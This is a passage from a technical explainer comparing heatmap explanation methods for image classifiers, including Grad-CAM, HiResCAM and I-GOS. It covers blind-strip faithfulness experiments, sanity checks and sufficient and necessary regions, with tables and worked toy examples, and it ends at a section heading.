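Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the average pooling, so that the two methods could differ. They report how far each heatmap lies from the locations that the network used. For HiResCAM the distance is always 0, which follows from the proof because the heatmap is itself the record of those locations. For Grad-CAM it averages between 0.63 and 3.03 depending on the class and network, so Grad-CAM's errors are not negligible on trained networks.

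Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% on the ResNet variant against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Crowd workers who saw the heatmaps side by side judged Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Like Petsiuk and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation. Averaging can spread heat over parts of the object that the network did not use, and the resulting heatmap looks better to people.

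The same blurring can make a good model look bad. Draelos and Carin show a model's heatmaps for two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, so a doctor relying on Grad-CAM might have wrongly rejected the model.

The gradients form a table with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every entry with the average of its column, which amounts to using one flat spatial pattern, scaled for each channel. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the single pattern that fits the table best when scaled this way. *SVD-Fusion CAM* proves that the flat pattern can at most match this fit. On real images, the best single pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients, so the averages accounted for no more than that.

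### Areas the network cannot see

In the bottom row of the table, the unused position is the hottest. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a realistic network in which this happens. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16 and trained the network on ImageNet. Its last feature maps are 14 by 14. Throughout training, the researchers held at zero all the weights that connect the bottom 9 rows to the first fully connected layer, so nothing in those rows can affect the answer.

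Cells in the top 5 rows still respond to pixels some way below them, because each convolution takes in neighbouring positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these connections back to the picture and found that the network does not use a strip 54 pixels high along the bottom, or 24% of the picture. The network still works well, with the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the unused strip.

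They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They joined parts of two ImageNet photographs for one set and used an image generator for the other. A false mark would mislead most on these pictures, because a viewer who saw heat on the animal in the blind strip would naturally take it for a second piece of evidence, perhaps a second sufficient region, even though the network cannot see that animal.

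Their measure divides the heatmap's size inside the strip by its size over the whole picture, where size is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A uniform heatmap would score about 49 out of 100, and a correct one would score 0.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
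| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A heatmap with Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat in the strip. The score is calculated from squares, so it isn't the percentage of heat there. The typical error is therefore moderate, but the score varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4, so some heatmaps are much worse than others.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM help locate the cause because they don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights a channel by the classifier's output when only the areas where that channel responds are visible. Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the class score falls when the channel is removed. Both mark the blind strip about as much as Grad-CAM does. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight, so a better weight doesn't help as long as it applies to the whole feature map.

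HiResCAM's heatmap is zero over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture has no effect on the network's output. The rest of the zero area contains pixels that affect the output through cells higher up in the last feature maps. HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells affect the output, but the enlarged heatmap wrongly suggests that none of the pixels directly beneath the other cells do.

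Few real networks are built to ignore part of the image, so the experiment shows that Grad-CAM can highlight an ignored region, but not how often it does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the linear layer ignores the lower half of the image and there are more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the ignored half.

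### What the randomisation tests show

The main evidence in Grad-CAM's favour is that it passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, including the weight test described earlier, which replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers.

In their other test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these false labels. This network does no better than chance on new pictures. A heatmap method that explains what a network has learned should give different results for this network and for one trained on the true labels. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did change, becoming more broken up. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, much like an edge detector, which uses no information from the network.

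Passing both tests shows that Grad-CAM's output depends on the learned weights and on the relation between pictures and labels. This is an advantage over methods that mostly redraw the picture, but it does not show that the network used the hot places. In the bottom row of the two-position table, changing the left gradient from 1 to −1 would turn the whole Grad-CAM heatmap blank. The weight test measures this kind of sensitivity, yet the original heatmap was hottest on a position with no influence. Adebayo and colleagues meant the tests for ruling methods out, and hoped their paper would be a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

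The tests do detect gross faults. Eigen-CAM builds its heatmap from the dominant pattern in the feature maps, without using the class. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, its heatmaps barely changed when the final layers were randomized, and in the blind-strip experiment it did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap.

The tests are unreliable for ranking the methods that remain. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that heatmaps of pure noise do extremely well on the weight test, because two unrelated patterns of noise are never similar. They also show that randomizing the upper layers should change a faithful heatmap only partly. Channels with strong responses tend to remain influential after the layers above them become random, and a feature that the lower layers ignore stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. This may partly explain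 why Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed close to the originals on one measure of similarity. Guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test, clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the classifier.

The outcome of a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that object and passed.

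## I-GOS: optimising a mask with integrated gradients

I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) hides parts of the image and measures the classifier's output. It adjusts the hidden area until hiding a small part of the image causes a large drop in that output, then uses the final mask as the heatmap. Grad-CAM instead computes its heatmap from activations and gradients inside the network, without testing how the output changes when the highlighted areas are hidden.

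### The mask method

I-GOS improves on an earlier method. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up explanation as a "deletion game", in which the aim is to find the smallest removal that makes the classifier's confidence collapse. Later papers call their method Mask. In the form that Qi and colleagues use, the best mask $M$ is the one that solves

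$$\min_{M}\; f_c\big(\Phi(M)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M), \qquad \Phi(M) = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot b$$

where $x$ is the picture, $b$ is the fill image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask is 1 where the picture stays and 0 where the fill image replaces it, so the heatmap is $1-M$.

The first term is the confidence that remains after the removal. The second penalises size by adding up how much the mask removes. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells of the mask, so it penalises ragged or scattered shapes. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much a removal must lower the confidence to offset its size and shape penalties.

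Total variation also penalises marking two separate places more than marking one place of the same total size. In a row of six cells, removing the third and fourth gives the mask values 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which change twice along the row. Removing the second and fifth gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, which change four times. The size penalty is the same, but the smoothness penalty is twice as high for the separated cells.

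Fong and Vedaldi used a 28 by 28 mask, enlarged it to the size of the picture, and adjusted it over 300 steps of gradient descent. Usefully, anyone can test the result by editing the picture. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly removed a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand did lower the classifier's confidence more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars.

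They also describe a "preservation game", where the goal is to find the smallest part of the picture that keeps the confidence high. This is close to searching for a sufficient region. I-GOS uses the deletion game, whose solution need not contain a sufficient region.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the mask in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. It stops at a local optimum, where no small change helps, even if a much better mask exists further away. In two of Qi and colleagues' examples, the Mask method highlighted a person in a picture of a yawl (a sailing boat) and the grass in a picture of an impala.

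An invented example with a single mask value $m$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the confidence is $2m$ up to $m = 0.5$ and stays at 1 above that, because half-strength evidence is enough for the classifier. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and no smoothness term, the objective is 1 with the whole picture visible ($m=1$) and 0.1 with everything removed ($m=0$). But at $m=0.9$ it is 1.01, because the confidence is still 1 and the size penalty adds 0.01. Gradient descent that starts from the whole picture therefore stays there.

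Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by starting from a mask that already works. It is the smallest circle in the centre of the picture whose removal causes 99% of the drop in confidence that blurring the whole picture would. The search can still stop at a poor solution later.

### Integrated gradients

The flat stretch in this example is also a problem for heatmaps made from plain gradients, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method fades the picture in from the fill image along a straight line, measures the gradient all the way along, and gives pixel $i$ the value

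$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In their example, the output equals the single input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input doesn't matter. From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the fill image. Software replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

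Integrated gradients can give no credit to evidence that would have been enough on its own, even when the credit adds up to the right total. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, which start at 0 and rise in a straight line to 2.9 and 3. The second input is larger all along the line, so it gets all 3 units of credit and the first gets none, although the first alone would have produced 2.9. I-GOS can partly correct for this because it recomputes the gradient after masking part of the image.

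Integrated gradients look noisy when used directly as heatmaps. Qi and colleagues found that with a grey fill image, very bright and very dark pixels are highlighted whether or not they matter, because the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the fill. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, give another cause. Each small step along the line has a part parallel to the gradient and a part at right angles to it, which moves credit between pixels without changing the output. For example, with a gradient of (2, 1) and a step of (1, −1), the output rises by 1 and the two pixels get credits of 2 and −1. Keeping only the part parallel to the gradient would give them 0.8 and 0.2.

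### The I-GOS algorithm

Mask optimisation has an unusual feature that Qi and colleagues exploit. Its designers already know roughly where the confidence is lowest, namely at $M=0$, where only the fill image is left. That mask is far too large to be an explanation, but it gives the search a direction. I-GOS therefore replaces the gradient of the confidence with an average over progressively weaker versions of the current mask:

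$$G(M) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \nabla_{M}\, f_c\big(\Phi(\tfrac{k}{20}\,M)\big)$$

Qi and colleagues usually average over 20 versions, as here. The full procedure is:

1. Start with $M=1$ everywhere, so the whole picture is visible.
2. Make 20 copies of the mask, scaled to 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to full strength. Enlarge each to the size of the picture.
3. Use each copy to blend the picture with a heavily blurred version of itself, adding different random noise to the picture each time.
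4. Run the classifier on all 20 blends, backpropagate to the mask, and average the gradients.
5. Add the gradients of the size and smoothness penalties. Call the total $T$.
6. Choose a step size $\alpha$ by line search, subtract $\alpha T$ from the mask, and clip the values to between 0 and 1.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the mask settles, usually after 10 to 20 rounds.

The line search begins with a large step and shrinks it by a fixed factor until

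$$F(M-\alpha T) - F(M) \le -\alpha\beta\lVert T\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the full objective and $\beta$ is 0.0001. In words, the step must lower the objective by at least a tiny amount, which grows with the step. If the step size shrinks to a preset minimum without passing, I-GOS uses the minimum anyway.

In the example with one mask value, five copies are enough to show the effect. At $m=1$ the copies are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The confidence has a slope of 2 at the first two and 0 at the rest. A change in $m$ changes each copy in proportion to its strength, so the contributions are 0.4, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.24. The size penalty contributes 0.1 in the opposite direction, which leaves $T=0.14$. A step size of 1 would move the mask to 0.86 and make the objective slightly worse, at 1.014. A step size of 10 takes the mask below zero, clipping brings it back to 0, and the objective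 falls to 0.1. Qi and colleagues want a large first step because a small one can fail the test, as the step size of 1 would here.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University team behind I-GOS, explains the method more simply. I-GOS lowers the average confidence over many blends of the picture and the fill image, instead of the confidence on one masked picture. Apart from the added noise, the averaged gradient is the ordinary gradient of this average confidence. The average still has a slope where the original confidence is flat.

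Qi and colleagues have no proof that the procedure converges, though they never saw it diverge. They prove that on a quadratic function whose lowest point is the fill image, the averaged gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant. Averaging can therefore improve the search direction only if the classifier's function is more complicated than that, as it is for deep networks.

The published comparison of final objective values supports I-GOS. With a 28 by 28 mask on VGG19, I-GOS reached a lower total than Mask at all three penalty settings, for example 0.224 against 0.335 with the weakest penalties. It is less clear how much integrated gradients contributed, because I-GOS also differs from Mask in its line search and added noise. The published ablations remove one part of the method at a time, but none replaces integrated gradients with the ordinary gradient while keeping everything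 else the same.

### Noise and low-resolution masks

When the search is for the removal that most lowers the network's score, a mask with enough freedom can create adversarial changes. These are tiny alterations that flip the network's answer without removing anything a person would call evidence, like those that made a network label a picture of a cat and a dog "airliner". In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted.

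I-GOS has four defences against adversarial masks. The blurred fill image avoids the hard edges that black or grey patches create, and the total variation penalty discourages fine patterns in the mask. Added noise makes it harder to find a mask that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. A low-resolution mask also leaves fewer values to adjust, with 784 in a 28 by 28 mask compared with 50,176 in a 224 by 224 one.

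Qi and colleagues' ablations on VGG19 show which defences matter at which resolution.

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

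Adding noise makes a large difference to full-resolution masks but very little to 28 by 28 masks. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the mask made with noise covered the entire legs. The mask made without noise did worse on insertion. Qi and colleagues suspect that it covered only a part of each leg, which may have been enough to lower the classifier's confidence.

Removing the total variation penalty, which keeps the mask smooth, improves the deletion score at both resolutions but makes the insertion score much worse. Tuning the method on deletion alone would therefore have led to dropping the penalty, producing masks that disrupt the classification efficiently when deleted but contain less of the evidence needed for it.

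### In what sense I-GOS is gradient-based

Qi and colleagues divide heatmap methods into one-step backpropagation methods, such as Grad-CAM, and perturbation methods, such as I-GOS. The division depends on what justifies the heatmap. Grad-CAM applies a formula to gradients and feature maps, while I-GOS optimises a mask by calculating throughout how removing the masked regions affects the classifier.

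I-GOS uses gradients at every step, so it needs access to the network's internals, unlike Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE, which only runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked images. I-GOS also follows a single path from a single starting point, so it returns one mask and does not search for others that would work equally well.

### The comparison with Grad-CAM

The fair way to compare I-GOS with Grad-CAM on Qi and colleagues' 5,000 ImageNet images is at Grad-CAM's own resolution, which is 14 by 14 on VGG19 and 7 by 7 on ResNet50.

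| Method | VGG19 deletion | VGG19 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.1753 | 0.5647 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1527 | 0.5938 | 0.1675 | 0.6521 |
| I-GOS | 0.1213 | 0.6387 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |

I-GOS does better than Grad-CAM on all four scores, but its lead varies by network. Its deletion score is 21% lower than Grad-CAM's on VGG19 and only 4% lower on ResNet50. One possible reason is that averaging the gradients does not harm Grad-CAM's heatmaps on ResNet50, but can hide or misplace evidence on VGG19. The finer grid on VGG19 may also give I-GOS more room to improve. Mask optimises the same objective as I-GOS but does worse than Grad-CAM on both networks, so optimising a mask helps only if the optimisation works well.

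I-GOS can also produce finer heatmaps. At 224 by 224 on VGG19, it scored 0.0336 for deletion and 0.5246 for insertion, compared with 0.1082 and 0.5139 for RISE. Integrated gradients used directly had a good deletion score (0.0663) but by far the worst insertion score (0.2551). Insertion scores tend to be higher on coarse grids because each revealed cell shows more context, so a lower insertion score at high resolution doesn't necessarily mean a worse heatmap.

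I-GOS is slower than Grad-CAM. On ResNet50 with one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, I-GOS took about 6 seconds per picture, while Grad-CAM took less than 1. Mask took 14 to 17 seconds and RISE about 62.

I-GOS optimises an objective very close to the deletion score, which partly explains its deletion results. Grad-CAM has no such objective. I-GOS also optimises its mask over a blur, the same kind of fill that Qi and colleagues used for the scores. Fong and Vedaldi tested whether masks made with a blur also work with other fills. They simplified their own masks to on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 pictures, and the confidence fell quickly whether the fill was a blur, a constant colour or noise.

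The choice of fill can still change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared rankings of heatmap methods under nine fill images and found deletion too dependent on the fill to be reliable, both on a ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Insertion was more stable, though less so on the transformer. I-GOS's lead over Grad-CAM on insertion is therefore better evidence for it than its deletion results. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* also considers insertion much more important than deletion, because adversarial masks do badly on it.

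### Newer methods

Recent comparisons mostly use iGOS++, which adds insertion to the objective, so they are only indirect evidence about I-GOS. Trędowicz and colleagues tested iGOS++ on two vision transformers against their own method, SEAMS, which optimises a mask to preserve the classifier's output. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings, average confidence was 43% and 45% with iGOS++ and 74% and 76% with SEAMS. Even plain integrated gradients did better than iGOS++, at 51% and 50%. iGOS++ came second on one of the two networks in their deletion test, which removes the least relevant pixels first.

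Methods that search over image regions now score best on insertion and deletion. They divide the picture into pieces and run the model on many combinations, without using gradients. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* compared them with iGOS++ on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. On one set of questions, iGOS++ scored 0.775 for insertion and 0.754 for deletion, while the best search method scored 0.935 and 0.367. I-GOS is therefore no longer a strong example of what heatmaps can do, although its results against Grad-CAM are still valid.

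### Where I-GOS fails

Qi and colleagues show one image for which I-GOS found an adversarial mask despite all its defences. In the insertion test, the model's confidence stayed flat until almost every pixel had been restored. According to the later retrospective, I-GOS often finds masks that break an important feature without covering all of it, and the problem gets worse at higher resolutions.

They also report that I-GOS usually works badly when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its answer is wrong. The first limit makes sense because a confidence near zero can barely decrease, so the penalties dominate the objective. The second is more serious in practice because a wrong answer is often the reason someone wants an explanation.

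Some of the pictures that Qi and colleagues present as successes contain a different problem. ResNet50's confidence in "traffic light" was 95.1% when I-GOS revealed 1.3% of the pixels over the blur, but it was still 18.7% when 23.5% of the pixels were removed. For a boxer dog, revealing 2.8% of the pixels gave 83.2%, and removing 18.1% still left 15.5%. If the small revealed area were the only evidence, removing an area several times larger should not have been necessary. The team saw the same thing in a picture of a school bus, where the confidence was high both with only the marked area visible and with that area removed, and began to suspect that the classifier had more than one way to recognise such pictures.

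## A small worked example: several sufficient regions, one heatmap

The school bus picture gives only a hint, because we don't have a full list of the regions that are sufficient for a real network. This section uses invented classifiers with rules simple enough that we can work out every sufficient region by hand. Each one scores a picture for "goldfinch" against a single rival class, and hidden parts of the picture produce no response.

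### Regions that add up

Suppose the bird's head adds 10 to the class score, its tail adds 4, and the rival class always scores 0. The whole picture scores 14, which gives a confidence above 0.999999. The head alone gives 0.99995 and the tail alone gives 0.98. Both pass the 90% test, so the picture has two sufficient regions that don't overlap.

If this classifier ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and the head and the tail fill one cell each, Grad-CAM gives the head a heat of 1 and the tail 0.4. The tail shows up but looks unimportant, as in the earlier goldfinch example. A lower cut-off doesn't solve this. With the rival at 0, a region passes the test if it adds at least about 2.2, however much the head adds. If the head added 40, the tail's heat would fall to 0.1, but the tail would still be just as sufficient.

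Classifiers that work differently can also produce the same heatmap. If the head and the tail add 10 each, both have a heat of 1 and either is enough. If they add 1.5 each, both still have a heat of 1, but the classifier needs the two together, because the whole picture gets 0.95 and either part alone gets 0.82, short of the required 0.86.

An ideal I-GOS mask would make the original tail as hot as the head. Hiding only the head leaves the confidence at 0.98, so the mask has to hide both parts to lower it much. But it would also hide both parts for the classifier that needs the two together, as long as the size penalty is weak.

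### Only the stronger region counts

Now let the class score be the larger of two responses, 10 from a head channel and 9 from a tail channel. The tail alone gives a confidence of 0.9999. With the whole picture visible, a small change in the tail channel leaves the larger response at 10. The tail channel's gradient is therefore zero in every cell, so its Grad-CAM weight is zero and the heatmap is blank on the tail, even though the tail alone would have been enough. The tail would still be blank if its response rose to 9.99, but at 10.01 the head would be blank instead.

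HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ miss the tail too, since both depend on the same gradient. Integrated gradients also misses it, as in the earlier example with inputs of 2.9 and 3. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) replaced gradients with differences from a reference input, but listed maximum operations as an open question.

Small changes to the tail don't affect this score, which the head determined, so the blank tail is not exactly an error. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that hiding the head would change the answer.

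How likely this is depends on the network. In ResNet50 the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages, so the network can't take a maximum after the layer that Grad-CAM uses. VGG's fully connected layers can compute a maximum, because the larger of $h$ and $t$ equals $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-t)$.

Averaging the gradients can even make the second region appear in the heatmap if both regions activate the same channel. Suppose a channel responds with 10 at the head and 9 at the tail, and the classifier keeps only the channel's largest response. The gradient is 1 at the head and 0 elsewhere, but Grad-CAM applies the average gradient to the whole channel and gives the tail a heat of 0.9. HiResCAM uses the gradient at each location instead, so it leaves the tail blank.

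### Why the gradient is nearly flat at the full picture

Redundant evidence can make the gradient zero for every region. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero.

The softmax step has a similar effect. When the rival's score is fixed, the gradient of the confidence $p$ is the gradient of the class score multiplied by $p(1-p)$. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) also derives this factor. For the additive classifier, it is about 0.0000008 with the whole bird visible and 0.018 with the head hidden, so hiding the head makes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the tail about 21,000 times larger. Grad-CAM avoids the softmax factor by starting from the class score. I-GOS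 needs averaged gradients more because it optimises the confidence and begins at the full picture, where the factor is smallest.

Class scores flatten in real networks as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, faded 30 random ImageNet pictures in from black and ran GoogLeNet on them at intermediate brightness levels. The confidence levelled off for every picture, in most cases by a fifth of full brightness, and so did the class scores. For a photograph that GoogLeNet classified as "reflex camera" with a confidence of 0.994, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the confidence to 0.997. When a score is nearly flat, its largest gradients can therefore fall on pixels that the answer does not depend on.

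Integrated gradients helps with some of this. In the capped example, it gives each input a credit of 0.5. For the additive classifier's confidence, it gives the head 0.36 and the tail 0.14. These credits are usable, but the tail gets only 0.4 times the head's credit, and in the maximum example it still gets none.

The flat stretch also affects the average. Miglani and colleagues split the line at the point where the class score has made 90% of its rise, which came on average 28% of the way along for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The credits from the rest of the line are large positive and negative values that mostly cancel. They add up to only a tenth of the total, but on 2,500 ImageNet pictures their overall size was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the credits from the rising part. Leaving them out gave more faithful pixel rankings on all three networks. These measurements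 used class scores. I-GOS may be less affected, because the softmax factor shrinks gradients where the confidence is close to 1.

### Regions made of several patches

So far each region has been a single part, so a mask that destroys every region has had to cover all of them. When regions consist of several patches, a mask can destroy them without covering them completely. Suppose a picture has five patches, and the minimal sufficient regions are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}.

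In this example, patches A to E have responses of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. A pair's score is the lower of its two responses, the class score is the highest of the three pair scores, and the rival always scores 3. The confidence is 0.998 with A and B visible, 0.993 with A and C, 0.953 with D and E, and 0.047 with no complete pair.

Hiding any one patch leaves at least one pair whole. The smallest removals that break all three pairs are {A,D} and {A,E}, so an ideal deletion mask would be one of these, if we ignore smoothness. If the mask is {A,D}, it includes one patch from each sufficient pair but no complete pair, and showing only A and D gives a confidence of 0.047. The heatmap highlights D but not E, although the two play the same part in the classifier's rule.

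Grad-CAM would mark neither A nor D. If each patch has its own channel, it would mark only B, because B is the weaker member of the strongest pair and its response alone sets the score. The two methods' heatmaps then have no patch in common, and neither contains a sufficient region.

The deletion and insertion scores pull in different directions here.

| Order of patches, hottest first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
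|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, C, E | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| A, B, D, C, E | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The first order has the best possible deletion score and the second has the best possible insertion score. No order can have both, because the best deletion score requires A and either D or E at the top, while the best insertion score requires A and B there. A method that optimises deletion, as I-GOS does, can therefore score badly on insertion even when its mask is not adversarial.

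### Sufficient and necessary regions determine each other

A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The mask {A,D} is a minimal hitting set of the three sufficient regions, because dropping A or D would leave some region untouched. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation ("why this answer?") and a minimal set whose change can alter the answer a contrastive explanation ("why not another answer?"). They prove that each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the abductive ones, and that each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the contrastive ones. The proof is based on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

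As shown earlier, every necessary set overlaps every sufficient region. For a monotonic classifier, the minimal sufficient regions are also exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal necessary sets, meaning the minimal sets that overlap every one of them. The five-patch classifier has four minimal necessary sets: {A,D}, {A,E}, {B,C,D} and {B,C,E}. Their minimal hitting sets are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}, which are the classifier's minimal sufficient regions.

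*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a smaller example where the only sufficient set is {2,3} and the necessary sets are {2} and {3}. When there is only one sufficient region, removing any part of it is enough to change the answer. Ignatiev and colleagues note that, in general, the features that change the answer on their own are exactly those found in every sufficient set. The five-patch example has no such features.

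A complete list of necessary sets therefore contains the same information as a complete list of sufficient ones. A deletion mask gives at most one necessary set. The set {A,D} would also fit a classifier for which A alone or D alone is enough, so it doesn't determine which regions are sufficient.

In the theorem, a set of features is sufficient only if the classifier's answer stays the same whatever values the other features take, which is a stricter condition than passing a test with one fill image. With a single fill image, the duality requires a monotonic classifier, and the ladybug picture shows that real networks sometimes aren't monotonic.

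Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use the duality to search for both kinds of set, assuming monotonicity. Their method takes a minimal hitting set of the necessary sets found so far and tests whether it is sufficient. If it is, the method shrinks it to a minimal sufficient set. If not, hiding everything else changes the answer, and the method shrinks that hidden remainder to a new necessary set. In the five-patch example, a search that has found {A,D} and {A,E} would try {A}. {A} is not sufficient, and shrinking {B,C,D,E} gives, say, {B,C,D}. The next candidate could be {A,B}, which is sufficient. Canizales and colleagues search over named concepts such as "harbour" rather than patches, and they find hundreds to thousands of sets per picture for realistic models.

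Some evidence suggests that ordinary heatmaps tend to highlight pixels from small necessary sets. Ignatiev and colleagues trained decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 pictures, they pooled the pixels from the 100 smallest necessary sets. The pool contained about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. SHAP is another method that gives each pixel one number, and 40% of its top pixels were in this pool, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

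### What one number per pixel cannot express

Sharing out credit differently doesn't remove the limitation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics that switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley-Shubik splits it equally. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

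Shapley-Shubik gives the same numbers for "and" and "or", although it looks fairer. With two patches and an output of 0 or 1, the second patch switched on gets the credit if both are needed, and the first gets it if either is enough. Each patch therefore gets a half in both cases when the credit is averaged over the two orders.

For numbers that are meant to add up, the failure is provable. Suppose the output is 1 when A and B are both visible and 0 otherwise, and a heatmap gives them the values $a$ and $b$. The correct totals are 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for the pair, so the errors are

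$$|a| + |b| + |1-a-b| \ge 1$$

whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A single number attached to the pair has no error at all. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove a lower bound on the error for rules made of two overlapping groups, such as "A and B" plus "B and C", and in their calculations the bound grew exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that numbers attached to the right groups bring the error to zero. A heatmap that serves only to rank patches escapes this proof, though not the trade-off between deletion and insertion in the five-patch example.

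*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a paper by the I-GOS team, reports a related problem in extracting a few concepts from a network. If one feature identifies some members of a class and another identifies the rest, a single extracted concept can end up meaning "either of these". One such concept highlighted the red spot on the heads of male downy woodpeckers and a different area on females, which have no red spot.

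A logical formula keeps the groups apart. The five-patch classifier's rule is

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge C) \vee (D \wedge E)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". From this line a reader can work out the answer for all 32 combinations of visible patches. With A hidden, for example, the answer depends on D and E, and B and C no longer matter. *One Explanation is Not Enough* proposes formulas of this kind, known as monotone disjunctive normal form, as a fuller description of a classifier's decision on a picture.

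The formula loses some detail, since it treats {D,E} at 0.953 and {A,B} at 0.998 alike. It also changes with the confidence threshold and the fill image. Finding it takes a lot of computation. A grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion combinations, and even for a monotonic classifier, no method is guaranteed to recover every possible formula in a number of runs polynomial in the number of patches.

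## iGOS++ and the chest X-ray classifier that read printed characters

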